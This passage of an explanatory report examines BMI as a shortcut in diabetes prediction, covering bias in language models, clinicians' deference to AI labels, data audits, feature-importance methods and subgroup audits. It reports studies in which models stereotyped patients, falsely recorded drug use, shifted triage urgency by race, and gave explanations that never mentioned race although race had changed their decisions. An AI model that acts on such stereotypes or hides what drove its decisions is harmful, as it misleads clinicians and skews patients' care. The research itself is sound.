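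Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) showed in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that removing a feature can also improve predictions if, given the other features, it is related to the label and the true outcome in opposite directions. This gives no reason to remove BMI, because a higher BMI is associated with both a higher risk of diabetes and a higher chance of a diagnosis.

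It is unclear whether correcting the records for missed diabetes would raise estimated risk more for heavier or lighter people. Judged by HbA1c, the UK Biobank records missed 9.8% of cases in people with a BMI below 30 and 13.1% in the others, so a correction would raise the estimated risk of heavier people slightly more. But in the American data, HbA1c detected only 21% of the lighter people who had a diabetic result on any of the three tests, compared with 42% of the heavier ones. If the same were true in UK Biobank, the records would have missed about 34% of cases in lighter people and 26% in heavier ones, and a correction would raise lighter people's estimated risk more, though this rough calculation combines two different populations. To correct the records with confidence, a developer would need glucose and HbA1c results from people chosen without regard to weight.

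## Stereotypes in language models and their effect on clinicians

Doctors can use a language model to summarise notes, suggest a diagnosis or judge how urgently a patient needs care. A language model is a program trained to predict the next word in large amounts of text, including textbooks, case reports and everyday remarks about who gets which disease. It can therefore learn to associate type 2 diabetes with obesity without being trained on tables of patient data.

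### From a statistic to a stereotype

Two mistakes can turn a true association between a group and a disease into a stereotype. One is to assume that any member of the group has the disease because the group's average risk is higher. In the invented population used earlier, 10% of heavier people have diabetes, so a doctor who assumed that a heavier patient had it would usually be wrong. The other is to assume that only members of the group get the disease. Heavier people account for 600 of the 720 diabetes cases in that population (83%), but anyone who pictures every person with diabetes as heavier overlooks the other 120.

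A language model can make the second mistake even if the proportions in its training text are correct. Suppose that 83% of the people with diabetes in the text are heavy, and a user asks the model to describe a person with diabetes. If the model chooses descriptions in proportion to how often they occur, 83% of the patients it describes will be heavy, but if it always chooses the most probable description, all of them will be. The text may also exaggerate the association, because teaching cases often describe a typical patient.

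Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, measured this effect for race and gender in OpenAI's o3-mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which both work through a problem in writing before they answer. They asked each model to invent American patients with each of 18 conditions, using ten versions of the request and repeating each one 100 times, which produced 36,000 cases. They then compared the patients' race and gender with published American figures for each condition.

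The racial mix of the generated cases differed significantly from the published figures for all 18 conditions, including type 2 diabetes. With 1,000 cases per condition from each model, a gap of about five percentage points would be statistically significant, but many gaps were much larger. The share of at least one racial group was wrong by more than 20 points in 14 conditions for o3-mini and 16 for DeepSeek-R1. Both models usually generated too many Black patients, with a median excess of 44 points for o3-mini and 31 for DeepSeek-R1. An earlier study of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, found a median excess of 15 points. Both models also tended to exaggerate the share of whichever gender has the condition more often.

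Docking and colleagues read DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for 20 of the cases. When the model chose a patient's race or gender, its reasoning included claims that conditions were more prevalent in certain groups, but gave no rates. This fits the idea that the model picks a typical patient, and it may explain why models that reason at length did worse than GPT-4, but 20 cases are too few to confirm either.

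Inventing a patient also differs from diagnosing one. A teacher who asks for a single example may want a typical patient, and the model has no record of what it wrote for the previous 99 requests. The results matter more directly if medical schools use a model to write many practice cases, since students would see too few atypical patients. Docking and colleagues call for research on whether the same tendency affects clinical decisions.

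### When one habit suggests another

A model can also apply an association to a real patient whose notes do not support it. In *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave language models the social history sections of American hospital notes and asked whether each patient used drugs currently, had used them in the past, or had no recorded drug use. They then counted how often a model wrongly reported drug use for patients with none recorded.

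Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, falsely reported drug use for 66% of patients whose notes recorded current or past drinking, compared with 29% of other patients. For smoking, the rates were 61% and 30%. The task was to report what the note contained. People who drink or smoke may well be more likely to use drugs, so the association can be useful for guessing, but a false report of drug use can follow a patient from one doctor to the next.

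Sakib and colleagues deleted the mentions of alcohol to test whether the words themselves caused the errors. The error rate among the drinkers fell from 66% to 55%. These percentages imply that errors fell from 96 to 80 in 145 notes, so the words had an effect but explain less than a third of the difference in error rate between drinkers and other patients. The rest presumably comes from other differences between the notes.

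The same model made more errors about men who drank (71%) than about women who drank (54%). Sakib and colleagues regard this as a second stereotype, and they found a similar gap in a smaller model they had trained on such notes. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the percentages imply that there were only 41 women, and the Chinese model Qwen-72B showed the opposite gap.

Asking Llama-3.1-70B to reason step by step, with a few worked examples, lowered the error rate to 34% for drinkers and 7% for other patients. But drinkers' error rate, which had been about twice that of other patients, was now about five times as high.

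### Race and urgency in the emergency department

Race can influence a model's decisions about care, though not always in the expected direction. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) wrote several versions of 120 real cases from an American emergency department, changing only the word for the patient's race. They asked five open language models to choose a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). For each model, five copies first judged each case separately, and the researchers took the median answer.

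The table compares the Black and White versions of the same cases. Each model gave 1,440 pairs of answers because the researchers repeated every case 12 times.

| Model | Black version more urgent | White version more urgent | Pairs that differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 127 | 26 | 10.6% |
| MedGemma | 93 | 24 | 8.1% |
| Llama | 99 | 11 | 7.6% |
| Qwen3 | 80 | 25 | 7.3% |
| Phi-4 | 63 | 26 | 6.2% |

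When the answers differed, the Black version got the more urgent triage level about four times out of five. Some of the differences are probably random, because the researchers used a setting that lets a model answer the same question differently each time. Random differences should favour each version equally often. Subtracting the 112 pairs that favoured the White version from the 462 that favoured the Black version leaves 350 of the 7,200 pairs, so race changed the triage level in roughly one pair in twenty.

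Wang and colleagues then let the five copies read one another's answers and agree on a decision. They tried four ways of organising the discussion with each of the five models, and in all 20 combinations the Black version still received more urgent care, by an average of 0.02 to 0.07 levels. Removing every mention of race before the final step made little difference, because race had already influenced the triage levels and test orders the copies proposed. In a further run with two of the models, the team asked for written reasons. None of the 1,983 explanations for decisions that differed between the two versions mentioned race, so a doctor could not have learned from them that race had influenced the decisions.

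Wang and colleagues consider the difference a harm, even when it means more urgent care. An emergency department has limited staff and beds, so moving one patient up can delay another, and unnecessary tests and admissions carry risks. They also object in principle to care that depends on who a patient is instead of what the patient needs.

The study shows unequal treatment more clearly than it shows harm. The models' answers differed from the triage levels in the hospital records by 0.7 to 1.0 levels on average, far more than the effect of race. Four of the five models were very slightly more accurate for the Black versions, because they tended to underestimate urgency and rated these versions as more urgent. All 120 cases come from one source, and the researchers give no significance tests. They also do not establish why race changed the ratings. The models may associate Black patients with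 more severe illness, or training meant to remove racial bias may have overcorrected it.

A stereotype about weight could also increase some kinds of care while reducing others. The 45-year-old man with a BMI of 32 might get a glucose test sooner than a lean man would, but then wait longer for an antibody test.

### Body weight and the wording of notes

The closest experiment on weight tested the language doctors use about heavy patients. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote a case about a patient with type 2 diabetes, a BMI of 40 and knee pain, and others about sickle cell disease, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread pain. Each case had a neutral version and versions with up to 21 stigmatising phrases, which expressed doubt ("insists" instead of "reports"), blamed the patient ("noncompliant") or were demeaning. Test results and other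 objective findings were the same in every version of a case.

Nine language models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then chose what to do next. For the knee pain, they could continue the current plan (0 points), order an MRI scan or refer the patient to a surgeon (50 points each), or do both (100 points). Stigmatising language made the models choose less care overall. A single sentence had a significant effect, and the effect grew with the number of phrases. It was largest for fibromyalgia, followed by obesity. Phrases that expressed doubt reduced care the most.

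Huang and colleagues also varied the patients' names, ages, genders and races, but these details had far less influence than the wording. This is compatible with the small effect of race that Wang and colleagues found, although the two teams used different models and asked about different decisions.

The scoring assumes that more care is better, but not everyone with a painful knee needs both a scan and a surgeon. The shift therefore shows that the models' decisions depend on a doctor's tone, but not that the neutral version led to the right decision. The researchers also turned the models' reasoning off or set it as low as possible. Allowing more reasoning in the most affected model for each disease reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

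Because every version of the knee case had the same BMI, the experiment cannot show how a model would respond to a change in weight alone. A test that changed only weight would be harder to interpret than one that changed only race, because weight should affect some answers. For example, a model may be right to give a heavier patient a lower chance of type 1 diabetes. The lower estimate would reflect a stereotype if it barely rose when the notes also reported ketoacidosis and two types of antibody.

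A 2026 study in *Nature Health*, reported by SafetyNews, found that mentioning certain health conditions can lead chatbots to discriminate in subtle ways. Developers often train models to avoid openly offensive statements, such as calling everyone with a mental illness dangerous, but Xi Wang, one of the researchers, pointed out that stigma often takes a less direct form.

Much of this language comes from doctors. Huang and colleagues cite experiments in which physicians who read stigmatising notes chose less aggressive treatment than those who read neutral notes about the same patient. They also cite research linking the stigma of obesity to less engagement from clinicians, delays in seeking care and poorer treatment. One doctor's opinion of a heavy patient could therefore influence the next doctor both through the notes and through a model's summary of them.

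Poorer treatment of heavy patients does not show how often doctors wrongly blame a symptom on weight. The insulin delays that Thomas and colleagues found in late-onset type 1 diabetes are only indirect evidence, because the patients' age, as well as their weight, could have misled their doctors. To separate the effects of age and weight, researchers would need to compare doctors' decisions about heavy and lean patients of the same age with the same symptoms.

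### What success on hard cases shows

Recent systems do very well on unusual cases, where a model that relied only on stereotypes would do badly. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents a study published in *Science* in October 2026. The company's system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for general physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

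Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier account of the system. They converted 304 published cases into simulated consultations. Each one begins with two or three sentences about the patient, and the doctor or AI system must then ask questions and order tests. A separate language model holds the full case file and reveals only what the doctor or system asks for. If they order a test that the published case does not mention, this model invents a plausible result, because a missing result could be a clue to the diagnosis. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one.

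MAI-DxO uses one language model to play five members of a medical panel. One of them, "Dr. Challenger", looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could disprove it. The role is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stick with a first impression. Earlier models were prone to this error. According to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, GPT-4 always listed a blood clot in the lung as a possible diagnosis when a case began with the patient coughing up blood, but only 26% of the time when it began with a history of chronic lung disease.

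The panel may not be the main reason for the high score. In the 2025 tests, OpenAI's o3 model scored 78.6% alone and 79.9% as part of the panel. The panel did cut the average cost of tests and visits from $7,850 to $2,397, and a more expensive version of it scored 85.5%. These figures do not show how much Dr. Challenger contributed.

Another study in *Science*, from April 2026, used real emergency cases. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a patient whose records led an OpenAI model to correctly flag possible lupus, an immune disease that can inflame the heart. Across the researchers' experiments, the model matched or outperformed doctors in many cases.

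This is good evidence that language models can go beyond the most common explanation. It matters especially for the man of 45, whose diagnosis depends on somebody ordering an antibody test. A system that can request more information could order that test, but a formula that contains only age and BMI cannot.

Even so, high scores on difficult cases don't show how well these systems serve atypical patients in ordinary care. The journal publishes its cases because they are instructive, which gives both doctors and models a reason to favor unusual diagnoses. In a clinic, most adults with new diabetes have type 2, and a system that flagged a possible rare disease in all of them would lead to many unnecessary tests. The emergency cases partly answer this objection because they are more typical.

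The comparison with doctors also has limits. In a Korean report on the study, iNews24 (2026) cites an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that the doctors were general practitioners and general internists, while hospitals would normally give such difficult cases to specialists or a team.

An overall score can also hide a weakness in one group. A system that is right in 83% of 304 cases makes about 52 mistakes. If a patient's weight suggested the wrong disease in 30 of those cases, the system could get all 30 wrong and still score 83%. Success with rare diseases is also only indirect evidence of how the system would handle a heavy man with type 1 diabetes, because he has a common disease that is unexpected in someone of his weight.

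The published cases may also be easier to read than real records. Experts write them after the diagnosis is known and have no reason to include remarks such as "noncompliant" or "insists". A model that solves a published case could still recommend less care for the same patient when given a doctor's ordinary notes.

### When doctors follow a wrong classification

A doctor who reviews a model's advice could correct some of its errors if the doctor notices them. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians, who imagined treating a rare disease with a new drug. In the first experiment, the physicians saw 60 fictitious patients. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physicians decided whether to give the drug and then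 learned whether the patient had recovered.

The classification was meaningless because, in both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Physicians could have discovered this by comparing the groups' results, but they generally trusted the classification and had difficulty learning from the evidence against it. After the task, they rated the system's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average.

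The physicians' own choices may have made the classification look correct. Suppose a doctor gives the drug to 27 of the 30 patients in the "high" group and 15 of the 30 in the "low" group. On average, 19.5 patients in the "high" group will recover (0.7 × 27 + 0.2 × 3), compared with 13.5 in the "low" group (0.7 × 15 + 0.2 × 15). The doctor sees more recoveries where the system predicted them, although the drug works equally well in both groups. A clinic that tests mainly heavy people for diabetes and finds most of its cases among them can be misled in the same way.

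In the second experiment the drug had no effect, and the physicians did not realise this either. According to DHInsights, the results closely matched those of the same team's earlier study with members of the public. Vinas attributes the mistake partly to causal illusion, the belief that one event causes another when the two are unrelated.

The experiments deliberately used an imaginary disease and gave the physicians no information about each patient except the AI system's label, so trusting the label at first was reasonable. The experiments also had no comparison group that received labels from another source, such as a colleague, so the results do not show that physicians defer to AI more than to other advice.

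Doctors seem to resist bad advice better when they can judge a case for themselves. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which wrong AI advice with a fluent explanation reduced other participants' accuracy by about 21%, while physicians' accuracy held steady. Medical students deferred to the wrong advice more than experienced doctors did, which suggests practical experience helps.

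In a working health system, however, the doctors who reviewed the health-cost algorithm's selections corrected little of its racial bias, even though they had access to far more information about their patients than the physicians in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues.

A doctor's review also helps less when the doctor and the model make the same mistake for the same reason. Suppose each misses 45% of adults with new type 1 diabetes. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only about 20% of these patients (0.45 × 0.45). But if both identify type 1 only in patients with a BMI below 25, they miss the same 45%, and the doctor's review catches none of the patients the model missed.

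## Checking the data and the features a model uses

A developer can look for shortcuts by auditing the data before training a model, and by measuring afterwards how strongly the predictions depend on each feature. Both checks can show that BMI has a large influence, but they can't easily show whether that influence is a problem.

### Auditing the data before training

*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, a method from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for finding shortcuts that a dataset makes possible. For each patient, it uses the model's input (such as a photograph), the label, and attributes that might serve as shortcuts. These attributes can describe the patient, such as age, or how staff collected the data, such as the clinic or camera.

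Each attribute gets two scores. Utility is the amount of information that the attribute gives about the label:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label Y, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute A is known. The researchers rescale the result and correct it for chance, so that 0 means no information and 1 means that the attribute determines the label.

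Detectability measures whether a model could recover the attribute from the input. The researchers divide the data into several parts, train a second model on all but one part to predict the attribute, and test it on the remaining part. They repeat this until every patient has a prediction, then measure how much information the predictions give about the true attribute.

The second model could also guess an attribute from the disease itself. If older people have more skin cancer, a tumour suggests that the patient is older. When the disease affects the input, as a tumour affects a photograph, the researchers therefore train separate models for patients with and without the disease. They avoid this when the inputs influence the label, as risk factors influence death, because selecting patients by outcome can create false associations. For example, among people who died, those without serious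 injuries are more likely to have had a serious disease, even if injury and disease are unrelated in the whole population.

An attribute is probably a shortcut if both scores are high. ICT Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026), which reported the method's publication in *npj Digital Medicine*, gives the example of skin photographs from two clinics. One clinic saw far more cancer than the other, and one regularly placed rulers in its photographs, so a model could learn to associate rulers with cancer.

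Drenkow and colleagues audited a public collection of 25,331 skin images with labels for malignant and benign growths.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

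The three attributes with the highest scores have nothing to do with the patient. Image height and width can indicate the camera or clinic, and a model could still recover them after the researchers resized every picture to the same dimensions. Skin colour scored zero, which means only that it had no association with the label. A model could still do worse on dark skin if the collection contained few pictures of it.

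A utility of 0.05 looks negligible, so the researchers tested what a shortcut of that strength could do. They added an artificial mark to the images, varied how closely it matched the label, and trained a model on the marked images. They then tested the model on images in which the mark had the opposite relation to the label. At the utilities in the top three rows, the AUC was about 0.2 lower than on images with the original relation. This drop is a rough upper limit, because the mark was always detectable and a new clinic would rarely reverse an association completely.

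The second audit covered 5,201 passages from clinical notes, and the models' task was to classify each passage as stigmatising or not. For two of the three types of language, the clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex. A model that relied on specialty could still perform differently by race and sex, because all the obstetrics patients were female and about 95% of the children's-medicine patients were Black.

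The third audit used 34,386 intensive-care records to predict death. Highly detectable attributes included a missing temperature reading, the use of a ventilator and drugs that raise blood pressure. Some attributes had enough utility to lower the AUC by up to 0.2 in the worst case. Ventilators and these drugs, like the chest tube in the collapsed-lung example, reflect both how ill the patient is and what the doctors have already decided.

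G-AUDIT cannot show whether BMI is a shortcut. Most diabetes models take BMI as an input, so it is perfectly detectable, and its utility is high because it is a real risk factor. Drenkow and colleagues acknowledge that a causal attribute can have high scores and be useful, so experts still have to judge each attribute.

The audit can also overlook a feature that matters only in combination with another, because it measures utility one attribute at a time. In the invented population, knowing whether someone is heavy reduces uncertainty about diabetes by 0.0098 before any rescaling, but knowing only whether they have the warning sign reduces it by 0.0002. The audit would therefore rank BMI far above the sign, although the sign identifies lean people at high risk.

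The method may be more useful for finding problems in how BMI was recorded. For records like those from Kuwait, where doctors measured BMI selectively, a developer could add "BMI missing" as an attribute and test whether it predicts the label.

### Choosing what data to collect

AEquity, another method for auditing data, helps developers decide which patients to add or which label to use. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, start with a sample of less than 10% of the training data. For each group of patients with a given label, they train a network to compress and reconstruct the records. They repeat this with increasing numbers of records and use the shape of the error curve to estimate how much data the group needs. If the estimates for two groups with the same label are very different, the label may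 mean different things in each group.

They tested this on the health-cost data that Obermeyer and colleagues had studied, using 1,024 patients. When the label was total cost, high-risk Black and White patients differed by 0.47 on AEquity's logarithmic scale. When the label was the number of active chronic conditions, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero (95% interval −0.04 to 0.16). The AEquity results therefore supported using the number of chronic conditions, the label that had also reduced the bias in the original study.

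In chest X-rays, choosing the training data with AEquity reduced the difference in AUC between Black and White patients by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the finding. But the difference can shrink while the model gets worse for both groups. For consolidation, in which fluid fills part of the lung, the AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.63 in White patients and from 0.65 to 0.61 in Black patients, and this counts as a 29% reduction in bias.

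Gulamali and colleagues compared groups mainly by race. A developer could compare lean and heavy people with diabetes in the same way, but the result would be hard to interpret because AEquity cannot show whether a difference comes from wrong labels or from diabetes developing differently in the two groups.

### Shuffling or removing a feature

Permutation importance is a common check on a finished model. It requires the model and a set of patients with labels. The developer shuffles one feature, so that each patient receives someone else's BMI, and measures how much worse the predictions become. As Hooker and Mentch (2019) explain in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, the importance of a feature is

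Σ [ℓ(f(xᵢ′), yᵢ) − ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)],

where xᵢ′ is patient i with the shuffled value and ℓ is the loss.

Shuffling can create impossible patients. Hooker and Mentch mention pregnant men, and *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) mentions retired children. In the invented population, only lean people can have the warning sign, but shuffling BMI gives about 480 of the 800 people with the sign a heavy person's BMI. The correctly fitted formula gives these 480 a risk of 42%, far above that of any group in the original data. They account for about a quarter of BMI's measured importance.

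The problem affects flexible models most. Hooker and Mentch simulated data with ten features whose true effects they knew. Two were correlated with each other at 0.9 and had the same effect as three uncorrelated ones. Random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above those three, and often above a feature with a 20% larger effect. Linear regression ranked them all correctly. Almost no training examples had one of the pair high and the other low, so the flexible models' predictions for such cases were unreliable.

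*TRIP* (2025) found the same inflation in its simulations, and *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) says it is typically unrealistic to assume that features are independent. The assumption is certainly unrealistic for BMI, which is correlated with waist size and blood pressure.

Removing the feature and retraining the model avoids impossible patients. The result is the increase in loss from the full model to the new one, which *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) calls leave-one-covariate-out. For the correctly fitted formula in the invented population, the two methods give these increases in average loss:

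| | BMI | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the feature | 0.051 | 0.020 |
| Remove it and retrain | 0.014 | 0.005 |

Shuffling BMI makes it look more than three times as important as removing it does, because the formula retrained without BMI adapts to its loss. Removal therefore shows whether other features can replace BMI, but not how much the original model uses it. If a model also has weight and height, removing BMI might change almost nothing, even if the original model relied on it for every decision.

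A compromise is to shuffle BMI only among patients who are similar in other ways. This keeps their records realistic, but it gives a low score to any feature that other features can largely replace.

### When weight, waist and BMI share the importance

Correlated features can hide a model's reliance on body size. If a model uses BMI, weight and waist size about equally, each may rank below age in importance, although together they would rank first. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) describes this spreading of importance and shows that when some features are more correlated than others, features with no effect can outrank those with a real effect.

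Developers can reduce this problem by shuffling or removing related features together. This method would suit the model that Brusini and colleagues built to find misdiagnosed type 1 diabetes, because its separate inputs included BMI, weight and recorded diagnoses of obesity.

The order of correlated features can also change when a developer retrains the model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking can have all of these properties when features are correlated:

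- It reflects what each model does.
- It stays the same after retraining.
- It puts every feature in order, with no ties.

When two features are correlated, one model can rely more on the first while another, equally good model relies more on the second. A single ranking of the features for both models must then either be wrong about one model or rank the features as tied.

If two features are fully interchangeable, retraining with a different random seed reverses their importance ranking about half the time. In an idealised version of gradient boosting, the family of methods that includes XGBoost, the feature the model happens to pick first receives 1 / (1 − ρ²) times the importance of the other, where ρ is their correlation. This is about five times when ρ is 0.9.

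One training run could rank BMI first in importance and the next could rank waist size first, although their order may be more stable than that of fully interchangeable features. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging importance over at least 25 separately trained models, which reduces the rate of reversals to below 1% but leaves interchangeable features tied. They also warn against relying on SHAP to find out whether a model uses a proxy.

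### How SHAP divides a prediction

SHAP is popular in medicine. *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (2026), a review of models for surgery, found 56 studies that tried to explain their models, 26 of them with SHAP. SHAP takes a trained model, one patient and a reference population, and gives each feature a positive or negative number. These numbers add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction.

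Shapley values come from game theory. The calculation starts with no information about the patient, adds the features one at a time, and records how much the prediction changes at each step. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when that feature is added, taken over all possible orders. But a model cannot make a prediction while a feature is missing, so the developer has to decide what to put in its place.

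That decision can determine how much credit BMI receives. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) compares several definitions of the Shapley value on data from 442 people who already had diabetes. The lasso model in the paper predicted how far the disease had progressed a year later. It used only BMI, blood pressure and one blood measurement, and gave the other seven features, including sex, a weight of zero.

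One definition fills in missing features with the values of a chosen baseline patient, and it gave no credit to the seven unused features. Another averages the model's predictions over patients who share the values added so far. It gave the unused features some credit because they can provide information about the features the model uses.

The second definition also fails when no two patients share a value. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that adding a tiny amount of noise to the data would make this definition give all ten features equal credit. Suppose a patient's prediction is 20 points above average only because of a high BMI. With an average patient as the baseline, BMI gets all 20 points. Under the second definition with noisy data, BMI gets two points, and so does sex, which the model ignores.

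The credit a feature gets also depends on the choice of baseline patient. If the baseline patient has the same BMI as the patient in question, BMI gets no credit. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) cautions that even an average patient may not resemble anyone a doctor would typically see.

The baseline definition is better for finding a dominant feature because it ignores features the model doesn't use. However, it mixes values from different people, so it can create the same impossible patients as shuffling.

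SHAP values for single patients can show how BMI affected an atypical case, which published averages, such as those of Pall and colleagues, cannot.

### Response curves

A response curve shows how a model's predictions change with one feature. To draw one for BMI, the developer sets every patient's BMI to 20, averages the predictions, and repeats this for 21, 22 and so on. The result, called a partial dependence plot, can hide differences between patients. If BMI strongly affects predictions for people without antibodies but barely affects them for people with antibodies, the average curve describes neither group. Individual conditional expectation plots avoid this by showing a separate curve for each patient. Both kinds of plot can include combinations of BMI and other features that no real patient could have.

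A plot of SHAP values against a feature looks much like a response curve but can mean something different. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a heart disease model. Among one patient and the 50 most similar patients, the SHAP value for age rose with age, but when the researchers raised only that patient's age, the predicted risk fell. Changing the age can also change the SHAP values of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, and a plot for age alone omits those changes.

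Günther and colleagues propose adding a band to the plot to show how much predictions change when only that feature changes. If the band is wide, the doctor should not read the plot as a response curve.

### Changing one patient's BMI

The most direct test is to change a patient's BMI, keep everything else the same, and record whether the decision changes. For example, take an invented formula for the chance that an adult with newly diagnosed diabetes has type 1:

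log(p / (1 − p)) = 3.5 − 0.2 × BMI + c × antibody.

"Antibody" is 1 after a positive GAD test and 0 if nobody has done the test. Setting c = 2 matches the 7.3-fold rise in odds that Shao and colleagues found. In a second version of the formula, a strong penalty reduces c to 0.5. The clinic refers everyone whose chance is above 10% to a specialist.

| | No test, BMI 23 | No test, BMI 33 | Positive test, BMI 23 | Positive test, BMI 33 |
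|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 2 | 25% | 4% | 71% | 25% |
| c = 0.5 | 25% | 4% | 35% | 7% |

Without an antibody test, raising the BMI from 23 to 33 reverses the decision in both versions. This is not evidence of a shortcut, because the formula has no other information to use. After a positive test, the first version refers the patient at either BMI, but the second refers the patient only at a BMI of 23. BMI is a dominant feature in the second version, since even a positive antibody test cannot bring a heavy patient above the threshold.

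The test is therefore most informative in patients with strong evidence that contradicts what their BMI suggests. A developer can repeat it on many such patients and report how often the decision changes. It also helps to record the probabilities, because a fall from 10.1% to 9.9% reverses the decision but means very little.

If a developer tests a model by changing only a patient's BMI, the altered record may be physically implausible. For someone 1.75 m tall, raising BMI from 23 to 33 means going from about 70 kg to 101 kg. A real person of that height and weight would usually have a much larger waist, and often higher blood pressure and different blood fats, but the altered record keeps the leaner person's values. If weight is also a feature, it no longer matches the BMI.

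The invented formula still gives a sensible answer when only BMI changes, because it has no other measure of body size. A random forest that also uses waist size may have had no similar patients in its training data, so a changed decision could result from how it handles unfamiliar cases. Changing weight and waist size along with BMI makes the patient more realistic, but the test then measures reliance on body size as a whole. Neither version of the test predicts what would happen to a patient who gained 31 kg.

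Some programs run this test in reverse and search for a small change that would alter the decision. They then give a counterfactual explanation, such as "the model would have flagged this man if his BMI had been 28". A complex model might still not flag him at 27, or at 28 when he is a year older, though a doctor might reasonably assume that it would. Günther and colleagues proved that such an explanation gives no reliable information about the model unless it holds over a range of values, and they recommend stating that range.

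### Use and harm

None of these checks shows whether a model uses a feature correctly. *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues that judging this requires knowledge of causes. For example, a diabetes model that includes both weight and height may predict lower risk for taller people. The model may be right to do this even if being tall doesn't protect against diabetes, because taller people weigh more at the same level of fatness and height can be used to correct for this.

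A high rank for BMI is equally ambiguous. In the invented population, BMI ranks first in both the correctly fitted formula and the penalised one, which misses every lean person with diabetes. Shuffling BMI increases the average loss by 0.051 in the correct formula and 0.016 in the penalised one, so BMI looks less important in the model that does more harm. The warning sign's importance is a better clue, because it falls from 0.020 in the correct formula to 0.0002 in the penalised one. But a developer who saw only the second number could easily conclude that the sign was useless and drop it.

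## Testing whether a shortcut harms some patients

Feature checks can show that a model relies on BMI, but not whether this harms any patients. A subgroup audit checks for harm by measuring the model's errors separately for defined groups of patients. If the errors differ between groups, further tests can help show whether a shortcut is the cause.

### Choosing groups and measures

An audit for reliance on BMI should include the patients whose BMI suggests the wrong prediction. Which patients these are depends on what the model is meant to predict.

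| | Patients the model may miss | Patients the model may wrongly flag |
|---|---|---|
| Who has diabetes? | Lean people with diabetes | Heavier people without diabetes |
| Who has type 1 and not type 2? | Heavier people with type 1 | Lean people with type 2 |

The usual comparisons by sex, age and race may not reveal a problem in patients with atypical presentations. A model could have the same sensitivity in men and women and still miss every lean person with diabetes.

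For each BMI group, the audit should report the number of missed cases and the sensitivity at the threshold the clinic will use for everyone. AUC cannot replace sensitivity, because a model can rank lean people well and still score them all below the threshold. Suppose a model finds 72 of 120 lean people with diabetes and 540 of 600 heavier people with diabetes. It misses 60 heavier people and 48 lean people, but it is four times as likely to miss a lean person with diabetes as a heavier one.

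The developer should also check calibration in each group, although broad groups can be misleading. In the invented population, the penalised model predicts an average risk of 4% for lean people, but only 3% of them have diabetes. A developer who grouped people by BMI alone would conclude that the model overestimates lean people's risk, even though the model misses every lean person with diabetes. To find the problem, the developer has to separate lean people with the warning sign (predicted risk 4%, true risk 9%) from other lean people (predicted risk 4%, true risk 1.5%).

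All these measures need labels that do not depend on weight, so ideally everyone in the test set should have the same blood tests.

### How much 30 cases can show

Even a large test set may contain few lean people with diabetes. Suppose it contains 30, and the model flags 12 of them. The sensitivity is 40%, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of

0.4 ± 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 30) = 0.4 ± 0.175,

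or 22% to 58%. Wilson's method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives 25% to 58%. The model might therefore find only a quarter of such patients, or more than half.

In the invented population, 1.2% of people are lean and have diabetes, so a developer would need to test 2,500 people to find 30 of them. Narrowing the interval to five percentage points on either side would take about 370 cases, which means testing nearly 31,000 people. Adding lean people with diabetes from other sources would be cheaper and can work for measuring sensitivity, but it would distort calibration by making diabetes look more common than it is.

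Thirty cases are still enough to detect a very large gap. The same 2,500 people would include 150 heavier people with diabetes. If the model flags 120 of them (80%) and 12 of the 30 lean people (40%), the gap is 40 percentage points, with an interval of 21 to 59. If it instead flags 21 of the 30 lean people (70%), the gap is 10 points, with an interval of −8 to 28. That result is compatible with either no gap or a serious one, so it would be wrong to report that the model works equally well in both groups.

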